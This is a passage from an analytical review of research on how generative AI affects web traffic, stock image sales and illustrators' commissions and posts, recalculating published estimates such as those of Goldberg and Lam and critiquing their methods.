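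Chapekis and colleagues adjusted for the length of the search, whether it began with a question word, whether it contained both a noun and a verb, and each person's general tendency to click. The odds of a click were still about half as high with a summary as without one, almost the same as in the raw figures. But searches with similar wording can have different purposes, which these controls don't capture, so the researchers make no causal claim. They also collected the results pages on 10 and 11 April, after the searches took place, so some people may have seen a different page from the one in the data.

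Agarwal and Sen's data can help check how much the kind of search matters. In the group with summaries hidden, people made 0.61 clicks per search when a summary would have appeared and 0.66 otherwise, so the searches that attract summaries drew only slightly fewer clicks even without them. A naive comparison of searches with and without summaries in the control group, 0.38 against 0.63 clicks, gives a loss of 40%, close to the April draft's experimental estimate of 38%. If Pew's panel behaved similarly, most of the gap in its data may be a real effect of the summaries. Pew's data alone could not show this, and it might not hold for 2025, when summaries appeared on fewer searches.

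### Publishers' own figures and Google's reply

Publishers report much larger declines. Chartbeat, which measures readership for news sites and other publishers, found that visits from Google Search fell by 34% in a year, according to AllMind's *Google Search referrals to the web have plummeted*. The fall was 60% for small publishers, 47% for medium ones and 22% for large ones. Publishers' total traffic fell by only 6% between 2024 and 2025, since readers also come through other routes. Chatbots replaced little of the lost traffic, accounting for under 1% of page views in the same data, according to Briefly's *Google's AI Referalls Tank, Sending Far Less Traffic to Online Publishers*.

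Summaries alone are unlikely to explain falls of this size. If each affected search lost 39.8% of its clicks, a publisher would lose 34% of its search visits only if 85% of them came from affected searches. It could not lose 60% even if all of them did. Google's summaries also appear comparatively rarely on news searches, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks*. So either news and other publishers lose far more clicks per affected search than the average website does, or much of the decline has other causes.

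Visits may have fallen between 2024 and 2025 for reasons other than search summaries. Google may have ranked the sites lower, readers may have moved to chatbots or social media, and the American presidential election may have drawn extra readers in 2024. UCLA Anderson Review cites an analysis by the marketing agency Seer Interactive in which clicks per search fell by 41% in a year even on searches without a summary. Business Insider's search traffic fell by 55% between April 2022 and April 2025, but Google had not launched AI Overviews during the first two of those three years.

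Some publishers can rule out lower rankings as the cause of their lost clicks. According to Digiday, the Professional Publishers Association, a British trade body whose members include Condé Nast and Hearst Magazines, says many brands' click rates fell by 10% to 25% in a year while their positions in Google's results stayed stable. The association gathered these figures from its members to present to the competition regulator, so they aren't a random sample. Still, they are much closer than Chartbeat's figures to what the experiment would predict.

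Google disputes the evidence that search summaries reduce visits to websites. It said that Pew's study used "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset", according to PPC Land. Liz Reid, the head of Google Search, wrote in August 2025 that the total number of clicks to websites was "relatively stable". That could be true even if summaries reduce clicks per search, provided people search more. The total could also stay stable while news sites lose visits to other kinds of site. Agarwal told Seufert that Google must have run an internal experiment on summaries. Publishing one with millions of users would settle much of the dispute, including whether people search more.

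Google also argues that the remaining clicks are of higher quality. If summaries mostly removed pointless visits, people who still clicked through after seeing one should be more engaged on average. The June revision compared how often people went straight back to the results, how often they left within ten seconds without doing anything, and how long they stayed. It found no meaningful difference in any of these. These measures don't cover subscriptions or purchases, but the available evidence suggests that publishers are losing ordinary visits as well as worthless ones.

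### Why news aggregators often had the opposite effect

Publishers had a similar argument with Google over Google News, which lists headlines and short extracts from many outlets. An aggregator like this can satisfy readers who only want the headline, but it can also lead readers to articles they would never have found. The second effect was larger in most of the studies reviewed in *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (Zhang, Cui and Zhang, 2026). Athey, Mobius and Pál found that people read about 20% less news overall after Google News shut down in Spain in December 2014. Chiou and Tucker studied a period when Google News dropped articles from the Associated Press and concluded that the aggregator had been raising visits to publishers. Calzada and Gil found smaller effects in Germany, where publishers had to opt in from October 2014, with the losses concentrated among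 outlets that stayed out.

A headline and a sentence usually leave the reader wanting the rest of the article, while a summary is written to answer the reader's question. Links inside the summaries accounted for only about 8% of all clicks in Agarwal and Sen's experiment. The 39.8% fall already accounts for those visits, because the researchers counted clicks to outside sites from anywhere on the page.

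The experiment and the Wikipedia study show generated answers replacing visits, but they don't estimate harm from training because the summaries rely on retrieval. In June 2026, Britain's competition regulator ordered Google to let publishers keep their content out of its AI features in search, but opting out may not help a publisher much. Agarwal and Sen point out that even if a publisher opted out, the summary would still sit above the links and discourage people from clicking. One newspaper's absence would matter only if the summary became noticeably worse or disappeared without it.

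There is some evidence that blocking AI crawlers can reduce a news publisher's traffic. According to *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025), about 75% of leading news publishers have blocked them, and these publishers' total traffic fell afterwards relative to publishers that had not. That traffic included visits by the crawlers themselves. The estimate for human readers is also negative but imprecise, so it is unclear whether blocking reduces human readership.

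Reddit, a large discussion site, seems to have gained from the summaries at first. Zhang and colleagues used sexually explicit communities as their comparison group because Google's rules exclude them from AI Overviews but not from ordinary search results. Across 105,012 communities, daily comments in those eligible for summaries rose by 12.0% relative to the comparison group after Google expanded the feature abroad in August 2024. The effect was more than twice as large in communities devoted to opinions and personal experience as in those devoted to facts. One possible reason is that a summary can fully answer a question about the capital of France, while someone who wants to know what it is like to live in Paris may go on to read the discussion.

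Most of the extra gain for experience-based communities disappeared after Google launched AI Mode, where people can ask follow-up questions without leaving the search page. The comparison has some weaknesses. American users had been seeing summaries for three months by August 2024, so part of the "before" period was affected. Explicit communities may follow different trends from the rest of Reddit. The study also counts comments, while a publisher funded by advertising needs readers, most of whom may never comment. Still, the findings are a reason not to apply the Wikipedia result to every site.

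### Chatbots and question-and-answer sites

A chatbot can replace a visit to a website even when no search page is involved. When ChatGPT launched in November 2022, it could not search the web and answered from what its model had learned in training. Padilla, Lam, Lambrecht and Hollenbeck compared 2,041 Americans who started using chatbots in 2022 and 2023 with people who started later. UCLA Anderson Review reports that the early adopters' use of search engines hardly changed for about 20 weeks and then fell by 21.7%. Searches beginning with words like "how" and "why" fell sharply, while searches for a named website held steady. Visits to the 500 biggest sites did not fall significantly, but page loads from the smallest sites, which together made up a quarter of web traffic, fell by 41.8%.

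People choose when to start using a chatbot, and they might start when their work or interests are changing anyway. For example, a student who finishes a degree could start using ChatGPT and stop searching for academic sources in the same month. The 20-week delay makes such a coincidence less likely but doesn't rule it out.

OpenAI added web search to ChatGPT in October 2024, first for paying users. In November 2026, OpenAI said that its searches had reached a fifth of Google's volume. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (Shi, Gu and Zhu, 2026) examined the desktop browsing of American households from October 2024 to July 2025 and found that 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions led to a visit to an outside site, compared with 31.1% of Google searches. Sites that rely on advertising, as many news sites do, received a smaller share of ChatGPT's referrals than of Google's.

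The 5.4% cannot be read as a rate of replacement, because many people open ChatGPT to draft an email or fix code, and they would never have visited a publisher for that. A better test is whether ChatGPT users search less elsewhere. Shi and colleagues found that households' use of conventional search engines rose briefly after they took up ChatGPT and was down by about 39% after 20 to 30 weeks, but here too the households had chosen when to start.

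A cleaner comparison uses 5 February 2025, when OpenAI opened ChatGPT's search to people without an account. Existing users who gained access on that date used ChatGPT more, but their conventional searches did not change detectably overall relative to those of people using Gemini, Google's chatbot. Among households that had searched relatively little beforehand, conventional searches fell by 3.71 a week, or 36%. This suggests that web search in a chatbot replaces conventional searches for some people. The evidence is less secure than that from the experiment on AI Overviews because it relies on comparing users of different chatbots and on dividing the sample.

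Question-and-answer sites show the clearest signs of replacement by chatbots that could not search the web. Zhang and colleagues report that del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs found a 25% drop in the number of questions on Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions, within six months of ChatGPT's release. Burtch, Lee and Chen also found a decline on Stack Overflow but no comparable one on Reddit, and they attribute the difference to Reddit's stronger social ties.

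The evidence on Wikipedia is mixed. Padilla and colleagues found no effect of early chatbots on its traffic. Lyu and colleagues, whose study Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan summarise, looked at popular, recently created articles. They found that readership fell more after ChatGPT's launch for articles that resembled what ChatGPT would write on the same subject. A model could draw readers away from some articles even if its effect on the whole encyclopedia was too small to detect.

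When a programmer asks ChatGPT instead of posting a question on Stack Overflow, the site also loses an answer that someone could have written, and that answer won't be available to later visitors, search engines or models. A missed visit to Wikipedia doesn't have this effect, because the article exists whether or not anyone opens it.

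## Stock image sales after a marketplace admitted generated images

Website traffic is only a rough guide to income, because a lost visit may mean a lost subscription or no lost income at all. Stock image marketplaces, which license ready-made pictures to businesses, bloggers and journalists, provide evidence on actual sales. Goldberg and Lam studied one with nearly half a billion images and videos. Its customers pay a monthly fee for a set number of pictures, and contributors receive 33% of the net price. If a customer pays $30 for ten pictures, the contributor of each one gets about $1.

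About six months after its December 2022 announcement, the marketplace began to admit generated pictures and required contributors to label them. It kept them out of branded content, which it also calls editorial. This category includes news pictures and pictures of real brands, and the marketplace worried about copyright in both. Moderators and software screen uploads, and the marketplace suspends contributors it catches mislabelling, so Goldberg and Lam regard the labels as reliable.

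### Comparing 1,841 small markets

Goldberg and Lam treated each search keyword as a separate market, so "tennis ball" is one market and "Starbucks" is another. They chose 1,841 keywords that each returned fewer than 10,000 pictures, which gave them about 3.3 million pictures by 62,124 contributors. Brand names accounted for 395 of the keywords, and the rest were ordinary subjects. For each market m in each month t, they estimated

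Y_mt = β₁·(months 1–6)_t·T_m + β₂·(month 7 onwards)_t·T_m + FE_m + FE_t + ε_mt

Y is the logarithm of an outcome, such as the number of new pictures, with one added to each count because zero has no logarithm. T is 1 for an ordinary market and 0 for a branded one. Each term in brackets is 1 in the months after the announcement that it specifies and 0 otherwise. FE_m removes lasting differences between markets, and FE_t removes changes that affected every market in the same month. β₁ then measures how far ordinary markets moved away from branded ones between the announcement and the start of the policy, and β₂ measures the gap after the policy started.

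These coefficients are differences in logarithms, so each corresponds to a percentage change of 100 × (e^β − 1), which is close to 100β only when β is small. For new pictures, β₂ is 0.786, and e^0.786 is about 2.19, so uploads rose by 119%. The paper's results section reports that figure, but its introduction presents the raw coefficients as percentages, giving the increase as 78% and the rise in total sales as 39%. Waikar repeats both of the introduction's numbers.

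The table converts the main coefficients and adds results from a newer version, as reported in an abstract that the Ryan Institute published for a talk in May 2026.

| Outcome in ordinary markets | Coefficient (2025) | Change (2025) | Change (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All new pictures | 0.786 | +119% | +136% |
| New human-made pictures | −0.217 | −20% | −15% |
| All active contributors | 0.636 | +89% | +47% |
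| Contributors of human-made pictures | −0.247 | −22% | −29% |
| All sales | 0.390 | +48% | +82% |
| Sales of human-made pictures | −0.379 | −32% | −28% |

In both versions, the market grows while human-made pictures sell less. The 22% fall in human contributors includes any photographer who switched entirely to generated pictures, so some of those contributors may still be earning.

In 2025, Goldberg and Lam found that generated pictures gave buyers a more varied selection. According to the abstract of the 2026 version, however, generated pictures are heavily concentrated in their characteristics, which may limit their value to the market, and human contributors are moving into niches.

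### Fewer uploads and fewer sales per picture

"Sales" here means sales of newly uploaded pictures, so part of the 32% fall simply reflects the fact that people uploaded fewer. Coefficients in logarithms can be added, which makes it possible to separate the two parts roughly:

−0.379 = −0.217 (fewer human-made pictures) − 0.162 (fewer sales per picture)

The last term is a fall of about 15%, less than half of the total decline. Only that part shows buyers passing over available human-made pictures.

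Goldberg and Lam recognise this problem, so they also examined the share of new pictures that sold. For human-made pictures, that share fell by 5.6 percentage points relative to branded markets. In ordinary markets it had been 24% before the policy. They argue that this is strong evidence of substitution, because the human-made pictures had not become worse. They measure quality with a program that predicts whether a picture will sell, based on its content and tags. Given one picture that sold and one that didn't, the program scores the one that sold higher about 72% of the time. That is better than guessing, but the program could easily miss a modest change in quality.

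Generated pictures seem to sell much less often than human-made ones used to. The clearest evidence comes from running the regression on plain counts instead of logarithms. In the average ordinary market, total uploads rose by about 53 a month while human-made uploads fell by 6, so contributors must have added about 59 generated pictures. Total sales rose by 3.4 while human-made sales fell by 3.5, so about 6.9 generated pictures sold, roughly 12% of those uploaded. The sales estimates are noisy. A contributor can make a living from a low success rate if pictures cost almost nothing to produce, and one human contributor complained on a forum that an AI artist "can just generate hundred images no problem".

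On these counts, about half of the sales of generated images replaced sales of human-made ones. The 2026 percentages imply a share of only about a quarter. This share strongly affects any estimate of harm, and it depends heavily on how the researchers set up the comparison.

### Human uploads fell before the policy took effect

In the first six months after the announcement, the number of new human-made pictures was already down by 14% relative to branded markets, the number of their contributors by 16%, and their sales by 13%. Generated pictures can hardly have caused these declines by competing on the site, since the policy had not yet started. A few appear in the data for those months, either because some contributors uploaded early or because the dates are imperfect. Only about 100,000 pictures came with a date, so Goldberg and Lam estimated the other dates from the pictures' serial numbers.

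Some contributors may have left in anticipation. Goldberg and Lam found forum posts from this period by people frustrated with the new policy, but none by people quitting over it. Anticipation also has to explain why sales fell. In their theoretical model, a smaller supply of new pictures can put off so many buyers that the remaining pictures sell less often. They got this result by assuming that buyers value a large selection much more than in the main version of the model. The result shows that the explanation is possible, but there is no direct evidence that buyers behaved this way.

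Competition from outside the marketplace could have had the same effect. Image generators such as Midjourney and DALL-E 2 were already open to the public in late 2022. A blogger could generate a picture of a tennis ball without visiting the marketplace, but a journalist who needed a picture of a real Starbucks shop could not. In that case, generative AI would have caused the early fall, but the marketplace's decision to admit generated pictures would not have. The data cannot be used to test this because they do not record when buyers make their own pictures.

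The two groups may instead have diverged for reasons unrelated to AI. For example, a cut in advertising budgets would probably reduce demand for generic pictures more than demand for news pictures. Goldberg and Lam compared the groups month by month for the year before the announcement and found few detectable differences. A long-running divergence is therefore unlikely, but the comparison can't rule out one that began at about the same time as the policy.

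The choice between these explanations affects the upload results more than the sales results. If the whole early gap was unrelated to AI and would have stayed the same size, subtracting β₁ from β₂ leaves a 7% fall in human-made uploads and a 21% fall in their sales. If the gap would have kept widening, the effect of AI is even smaller. If the early gap was anticipation, the effect of AI is the full 20% fall in uploads and 32% fall in sales. Most of the fall in uploads happened before generated pictures went on sale, whereas most of the fall in sales came afterwards, so the evidence that generated pictures reduced sales of human-made ones is stronger than the evidence that they led people to stop uploading.

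### Are branded pictures a fair comparison?

Before the announcement, the average branded market received 44 new pictures a month and the average ordinary one received 37. But 82% of the new branded pictures sold, compared with 24% of the ordinary ones. Branded pictures probably have different customers, such as news outlets that need a photograph of a particular company. The share of branded pictures that sold also had little room to rise. So even without AI, an increase in demand for all stock pictures could have raised sales much more in ordinary markets than in branded ones.

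To deal with this, Goldberg and Lam matched ordinary markets to branded ones that had similar numbers of uploads, sales and contributors before the announcement. In this comparison, sales of human-made images fell by 38%, more than in the main one, and total sales rose by 26% instead of 48%. Matching did not resolve the puzzle about timing, because uploads of human-made images were already down by 25% in the first six months, and by 30% afterwards.

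Another problem is that the sales records don't show when a picture sold, so Goldberg and Lam assumed that every sale happened in the month of upload. Pictures uploaded late in the study had less time to sell, which matters if it affects the two groups differently. Suppose that branded pictures usually sell within a month and ordinary ones take six. More of the recent ordinary pictures would then be counted as unsold, and their sales would appear to fall even if nothing had changed.

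Goldberg and Lam checked a subset of pictures again two weeks later to estimate how long pictures take to sell. Most of those that sell do so within a few months. When they spread sales over time to match this pattern, human-made sales fell by 34%, about the same as in their main analysis. The rise in total sales shrank from 48% to 13%, though they describe the results as similar to their main ones. The adjustment applies a single pattern of delays to all the pictures, so it doesn't fully address the concern that branded and ordinary pictures sell at different speeds.

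The records also don't count repeat sales, so the study would miss the loss if a photographer's most popular new picture sold 20 times when it would once have sold 50. It also omits continuing income from older pictures, which may matter more to established contributors than their latest uploads.

Spillovers could bias the estimate in either direction. If photographers switched from tennis balls to shopfronts, branded uploads would rise and the study would overstate the loss in the other group. If they left the site, uploads would fall in both groups and the study would understate the loss. Buyers might also switch, such as a café blogger who would once have licensed a picture of a Starbucks cup but now chooses a generated image of a coffee cup.

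Goldberg and Lam tried to reduce the problem of buyers switching between the markets being compared. They compared ordinary markets with branded ones, whose pictures looked so different that buyers were unlikely to substitute one for the other. In this comparison, human-made uploads fell by only 13%. The column headings in the corresponding sales table are wrong, but the columns appear to follow the same order as the main table, and the number of observations in each fits that reading. If so, human-made sales fell by 15%, about half the main estimate, and the share of human-made pictures that sold fell by 0.9 percentage points instead of 5.6. Goldberg and Lam call these results consistent with their main ones. The results point in the same direction, but they provide almost no evidence that buyers passed over human-made pictures.

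It is unclear how much to trust this check, because its formula as printed gives the most weight to the most similar markets, the opposite of what Goldberg and Lam describe. Either the formula is misprinted or the calculation did not do what they intended.

The next table converts the results of these checks into percentages. It also includes a Poisson regression, which models the counts directly and so avoids adding one before taking logarithms. The last column shows how many sales of human-made pictures the market lost for every 100 generated pictures sold. This figure is rough because it combines two separately estimated percentages.

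| Version | New human-made pictures | Human-made sales | All sales | Human-made sales lost per 100 generated sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate, 2025 | −20% | −32% | +48% | 40 |
| Sales spread over time | not affected | −34% | +13% | 72 |
| Matched markets | −30% | −38% | +26% | 60 |
| Dissimilar markets | −13% | −15% | +60% | 20 |
| Poisson regression | −15% | −41% | +46% | 47 |
| Revised version, 2026 | −15% | −28% | +82% | 25 |

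Sales of human-made images fall and total sales rise in every version, so the direction of both results seems fairly secure. The amounts are much less certain, so generated images might mostly add new sales or mostly replace sales of human-made ones.

### Which pictures lost the most

The marketplace requires a signed release from anyone whose likeness appears in a picture. Goldberg and Lam suggest that this helps photographers, since a generated face may resemble a real person who has not signed one. Human-made uploads fell by 17% in markets that consisted mainly of pictures of people, compared with 23% elsewhere. But human-made sales fell by about the same amount, 32% in those markets and 31% elsewhere. The release requirement may have encouraged photographers to keep uploading, but it does not seem to have protected their sales.

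According to the paper's abstract, small niche markets are particularly at risk. Generated pictures did add proportionally more to the supply in these markets. Uploads rose by about 163% in markets with fewer than 374 pictures before the policy (the median size), compared with 85% in larger ones. But human contributors lost more in the larger markets, where sales of their new pictures fell by 38%, compared with 23% in the smaller ones. Many buyers in niche markets may not have found a suitable picture before, in which case a generated one could sell without taking a sale from a photographer.

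The remaining sales of human-made pictures also became concentrated among fewer sellers. Goldberg and Lam measured this with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the sellers' percentage shares and reaches 10,000 when one seller makes every sale. For human-made pictures, the index averaged about 1,400, and the policy raised it by 539 points. A photographer with a small market share could therefore have lost far more than the average loss, while some larger sellers may have lost little.

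### Shutterstock's falling downloads

The marketplace study cannot measure a loss of customers across the whole site. If businesses cancelled their subscriptions and generated their own images, sales would fall in both branded and ordinary markets, and the regression would remove the shared part of the decline. The 48% rise in sales is relative to branded markets, so total sales could still have fallen. The study also followed sales for only about 18 months after the announcement, and image generators have improved a great deal since then.

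Company accounts reflect the loss of customers who leave, but they have no comparison group. Shutterstock's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $173.9 million, a third less than a year earlier, according to secwatch.observer's *Shutterstock Q3 revenue falls 33% to $173.9M* (2026). Revenue from data, distribution and services, which includes licensing pictures to AI developers for training, fell by 76% to $15.8 million. Content revenue, from licensing pictures and other media, fell by 19% to $158.1 million. These percentages imply that roughly $50 million of the fall came from data, distribution and services and $37 million from content, so much of it had little to do with selling pictures to ordinary customers.

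Shutterstock (2026) explained in its first-quarter results that data revenue can swing widely because it depends on when the company delivers large orders. The content figures are therefore a better guide to substitution, and they have been getting worse.

| Change from a year earlier | First quarter of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Content revenue | −12% | −19% |
| Paid downloads | 120.9m to 104.1m (−14%) | 111.7m to 90.9m (−19%) |
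| Subscribers | 1,079,000 to 993,000 (−8%) | 1,060,000 to 890,000 (−16%) |

Shutterstock's content revenue and paid downloads fell by the same percentage in the third quarter, so revenue per download stayed at about $1.74. The company does not seem to have cut its prices to keep customers, and one would expect downloads to fall if some customers had started generating pictures instead.

Shutterstock attributed the first-quarter fall in content revenue mainly to weakness in attracting new customers, which is also what one would expect if fewer people were finding the site. A small business that already uses an image generator may never look for a stock site, while another might still want a photograph but no longer reach Shutterstock through a search engine. Both would appear the same way in the accounts. The experiment on Google's summaries measured clicks to websites of every kind, so it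 gives no figure for lost visits to stock sites. The pending merger with Getty Images might also have distracted managers or made large customers reluctant to sign long contracts.

Shutterstock's third-quarter loss of $197.8 million is a poor measure of lost picture sales because it includes a $203.3 million write-down of goodwill. Goodwill is the amount by which the prices Shutterstock paid for other companies exceeded the value of their identifiable assets. The write-down used no cash. It may reflect lower expectations for future sales, but it does not measure sales lost that quarter. Excluding the write-down and some other items, secwatch.observer reports a profit of $16.7 million.

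### Getty's bankruptcy

Getty Images filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in the United States on 21 October 2026. Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating while a court supervises the reorganisation of its debts. Getty had already agreed a plan with its main lenders. Rijo (2026), in *Getty Images files Chapter 11 to cut more than $500m of debt*, puts its borrowing at about $1.46 billion. The plan would cut that by more than $500 million, cancel all existing shares and give the company to members of the Getty family and affiliates of the investment firm Koch Equity Development.

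Two of the bonds that Rijo lists, $539.9 million at 11.25% and $264.7 million at 14%, would alone cost about $98 million a year in interest. Debt on that scale can turn a moderate fall in sales into a bankruptcy. Suppose a company earns $120 million a year before interest and owes $100 million in interest. If generated pictures reduce its earnings by 20%, to $96 million, it can no longer cover the interest, while a rival with the same loss and no debt remains profitable. A bankruptcy is therefore weak evidence of how many customers switched to AI.

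Getty also had legal costs unrelated to selling pictures. Getty Images' *The Getty Family and Koch Equity Development Commit to Equity Investment* (2026) lists dealing with "non-operating legal liabilities" among the purposes of the restructuring. Stout's *Getty Images Chapter 11* names debt and legal bills as the main causes and says AI was also eroding margins. Ranking debt and legal bills above AI seems reasonable given the interest rates, but it doesn't show how much Getty would have earned without AI.

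Merging with Shutterstock might have helped Getty cut costs, but the deal fell through. According to a Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *Getty Images Files For US Bankruptcy, Advances Restructuring Plan* (2026), this was because of heavy debt and growing competition from AI imagery. Regulation was also an obstacle. American regulators cleared the merger without conditions in February 2026, but Shutterstock reported in April that Britain's competition regulator had provisionally found that it could harm competition in editorial pictures in the United Kingdom. The British regulator did not have this concern about the global market for stock content.

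Sales may also have weakened because iStock, Getty's cheaper site, ended its free trials. Free trials bring in people who might later pay, so ending them could reduce new subscriptions even if customers' interest in photographs had not changed. It would also affect subscriber numbers and revenue differently, since many people on a free trial never become paying customers. Without figures for people who left after the trials ended, we cannot distinguish the effect of ending them from that of customers choosing generated pictures.

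Getty's bankruptcy has not so far caused photographers to lose their income. Schrader (2026), in *Getty Images files for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware*, reports that Getty told contributors that royalties would continue and that October's should arrive by the 30th. The new owners have committed to invest up to $533 million, so they evidently expect people to keep paying for Getty's pictures. Creditors had until 30 November to vote on the plan, according to EconoTimes' *Getty Images Files for Chapter 11 as Creditors Weigh Restructuring* (2026), and the court has scheduled a hearing for 14 December to decide whether to approve it.

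The companies could provide better evidence by publishing sales of generic pictures alongside sales of news and sports pictures, which a generator cannot properly replace. Debt and a failed merger would affect both, so a much steeper fall in sales of generic pictures would point towards AI. The comparison would still be imperfect, because newspapers and magazines buy many of the news pictures, and those losing readers to search summaries may have less money to spend on them.

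## Illustration commissions and posts after an anime image generator appeared

Unlike contributors to stock sites, many illustrators draw to a customer's brief, so they risk labour substitution. Two studies examine what happened to illustrators after NovelAI, an American subscription service, launched an image generator on 3 October 2022. Its developers had further trained Stable Diffusion, an openly released image model, on anime-style pictures, so the generator was very good at the style of Japanese comics and animation but of little use for anything else.

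This narrowness helps researchers because artists whose styles the generator reproduces poorly can serve as the comparison group in a difference-in-differences estimate. A generator that was equally good at every style would affect all artists at once and leave no comparison group.

The two studies use different events involving the same model. Kim and colleagues use its launch, after which anyone could subscribe for $10 a month, to study Pixiv. Zhang and colleagues (a different team from the one that studied Reddit) use a leak three days later to study China. Hackers released the model, and people could then run it at home for free. Zhang and colleagues argue that government policy, language and payment systems had kept foreign generators out of China until the leak. Searches for AI painting on Baidu, the country's main search engine, rose sharply only afterward.

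### Orders on Mihuashi

Customers on Mihuashi, a Chinese commission site, post a brief and a price range. Artists apply, the customer picks one, and the site takes 5%. Zhang and colleagues compared orders for "tachie", full-length standing drawings of an anime character, with orders for wallpaper, week by week from January 2022 to February 2023. They report that the leak reduced the average price of tachie by 64% but increased the number of orders by 121% and revenue by 56%.

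Those three figures cannot all be right. Revenue is the average price multiplied by the number of orders, and 0.36 × 2.21 is about 0.80, a 20% fall. The paper reports log coefficients as percentages, as does the introduction to Goldberg and Lam's stock image paper. The last column below converts them to percentages correctly.

| Outcome | Coefficient | As reported | Converted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average price | −0.643 | −64% | −47% |
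| Number of orders | 1.21 | +121% | +235% |
| Revenue | 0.567 | +56% | +76% |

The converted figures are consistent with one another (0.526 × 3.353 ≈ 1.76). They are also more favorable to artists as a group than the published ones, because orders more than tripled while the price fell by less than half.

Dividing the order coefficient by the price coefficient gives a price elasticity of demand of about −1.9, meaning that each 1% fall in price went with roughly 1.9% more orders. When elasticity is below −1, as here, a lower price increases total spending.

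But this is a true elasticity only if lower prices brought in the extra orders, which the data can't show. The "price" is the bottom of the range the customer offers, not the final fee, and the average can fall just because customers place additional, cheaper orders. If 100 orders at 1,000 yuan (about $140) continued unchanged and customers placed another 235 at about 324 yuan, the average price, the number of orders and revenue would change exactly as in the table without any artist cutting a price. The regression on plain counts is fairly consistent with this explanation. It gives about 140 extra orders and 56,674 yuan of extra revenue a week, or 404 yuan per extra order, compared with an average of 844 yuan in the data.

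Most of the growth came from orders for personal use. After conversion, their number rose about nineteenfold and their average price fell by 63%. Commercial orders rose by 48% and their price fell by 9%. These figures imply elasticities of about −3 for personal orders and −4 for commercial ones, so the elasticity of −1.9 is not a stable property of this market that can be applied elsewhere.

The nineteenfold rise is suspicious. If wallpaper orders stayed roughly steady, the estimates imply about seven personal tachie orders a week before the leak and nearly 140 afterwards. Zhang and colleagues attribute the growth to cheap pictures attracting buyers whom high prices had excluded. That could be right, but a change in how the site labelled or promoted personal orders might produce the same jump, and the paper doesn't discuss this.

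The comparison also involves only two categories. The paper reports a standard error of about 0.000000000000002 for its price coefficient, but the formula needs many independent groups and doesn't work with two, so the real margin of error is unknown. If tachie happened to come into fashion that autumn, the method would count the resulting rise as an effect of AI.

The researchers collected 197,068 orders in 13 categories, but only about 15,600 were for tachie or wallpaper. They left out categories such as "avatar" and "original character" because the generator might have partly affected them. Including those categories would have been a useful test, since their prices and orders should have moved in the same direction as those for tachie and wallpaper, but less sharply. Without them, an order from a customer who switched from "original character" to "tachie" counts as growth.

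### Who gained from the extra orders

If the estimates are roughly right, buyers gained most clearly, including people who could not previously afford a commission. Artists as a group gained too. About a third of posted orders end in a finished picture, and for those, the converted estimate is a 97% rise in revenue. In the first five months after the leak, artists who had registered before October 2022 completed 97% of the orders and earned 98% of the revenue, so newcomers took very little.

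The data don't record whether any of these established artists used AI, so the study can't compare adopters with other artists, and its advice that artists should embrace the technology goes beyond its evidence. The rise in total revenue also doesn't mean that artists earned more per hour. They earned 76% more from posted orders for 235% more pictures, so hourly earnings fell unless the average picture took about 47% less time. This is one reason orders can grow without employment growing.

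Artists who used AI may have had good reason to hide it. In *But Can You Draw It Live?*, Shen, Carrera and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 members of a Chinese anime commission community that uses Mihuashi among other sites. Customers often want a drawing of a character they invented. They value the artist's effort and talking with the artist about the picture, and they expect artists to oppose AI publicly. An accuser can challenge an artist to an "AI duidu", a bet in which the artist draws a new picture on a livestream and the community votes on whether the disputed picture was made without AI. The stake is sometimes two or three times the price of the commission.

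These customers help explain why people still pay for commissions when a generator is free. They also make it less plausible that artists cut prices because AI lowered their costs, since an artist who openly used AI would have lost customers like these. But the norms may have become stricter since 2022, and people recruited through disputes about AI probably care about it more than the average customer.

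### Fewer posts on Pixiv

Kim and colleagues followed 674,668 illustrators and 59,887 comic artists who were already posting on Pixiv before NovelAI launched its image generator. A comic has to show the same character in the same clothes from panel to panel, which the generator could not do reliably because the same instructions gave a different picture each time. In November 2022, AI pictures made up about 22% of new illustration posts but only 4% of new comic posts.

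Over the six months from the launch, illustrators' monthly uploads fell by 10.1% relative to those of comic artists. Uploads by the two groups had moved together before the launch. The estimate is probably a little low because comics were also slightly exposed to AI posts. Illustrators' exposure was 22 percentage points, but only 18 points higher than that of comic artists. If the effect is proportional to the share of AI posts, the full effect on illustrators would be about 12%.

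Changes in uploads varied widely around the average. The top 1% of illustrators, who had been uploading more than 12 pictures a month, cut back by about 15%. Most of the rest of the upper half cut back by 7% to 10%, while the less productive half uploaded about 7% more. Kim and colleagues speculate that AI helped less experienced artists with sketches and details. The pattern may explain why earlier studies, which looked at professional or featured creators, found falls of 21% to 38%.

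The 10.1% estimate leaves out much of the most serious crowd-out, when creators stop posting altogether. Each creator is in the data only from the month of their first post to the month of their last, so an illustrator who quit in November 2022 drops out instead of counting as zero in every later month. The estimate therefore mainly describes people who kept posting, but less often.

Only 0.49% of the established illustrators used AI for more than half of their posts after the generator launched, although this figure leaves out anyone who used it for a rough sketch and drew the rest. Illustrators who arrived after the launch posted about 90% of the AI pictures. Newcomers who used AI uploaded about 15 pictures a month on average, compared with 1.6 for established illustrators.

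Viewers' attention fell more than uploads did. Pixiv users bookmark posts to save them, and new bookmarks per illustration fell by 28% to 32% relative to comics. Some of that gap might come from viewers who tired of AI illustrations and turned to comics. Such a spillover would make the loss look larger than it was.

### The triple difference

Kim and colleagues also estimate a fall of 14.3% for commercial illustrators, meaning those who linked to sites selling subscriptions or books in more than half of their posts. The fall for other illustrators was 9.4%. They compared the two groups with a triple difference, which measures the gap between illustrators and comic artists among commercial creators and again among everyone else, then subtracts one from the other. This removes the effect of anything that changed conditions for all commercial creators alike, such as a change in a subscription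 site's fees.

The table rebuilds the calculation from the paper's coefficients, which are changes in logarithms measured relative to non-commercial comic artists.

| Change in uploads after the launch | Illustrators | Comic artists | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial | −0.040 | +0.114 | −0.154 (−14.3%) |
| Non-commercial | −0.099 | 0 | −0.099 (−9.4%) |

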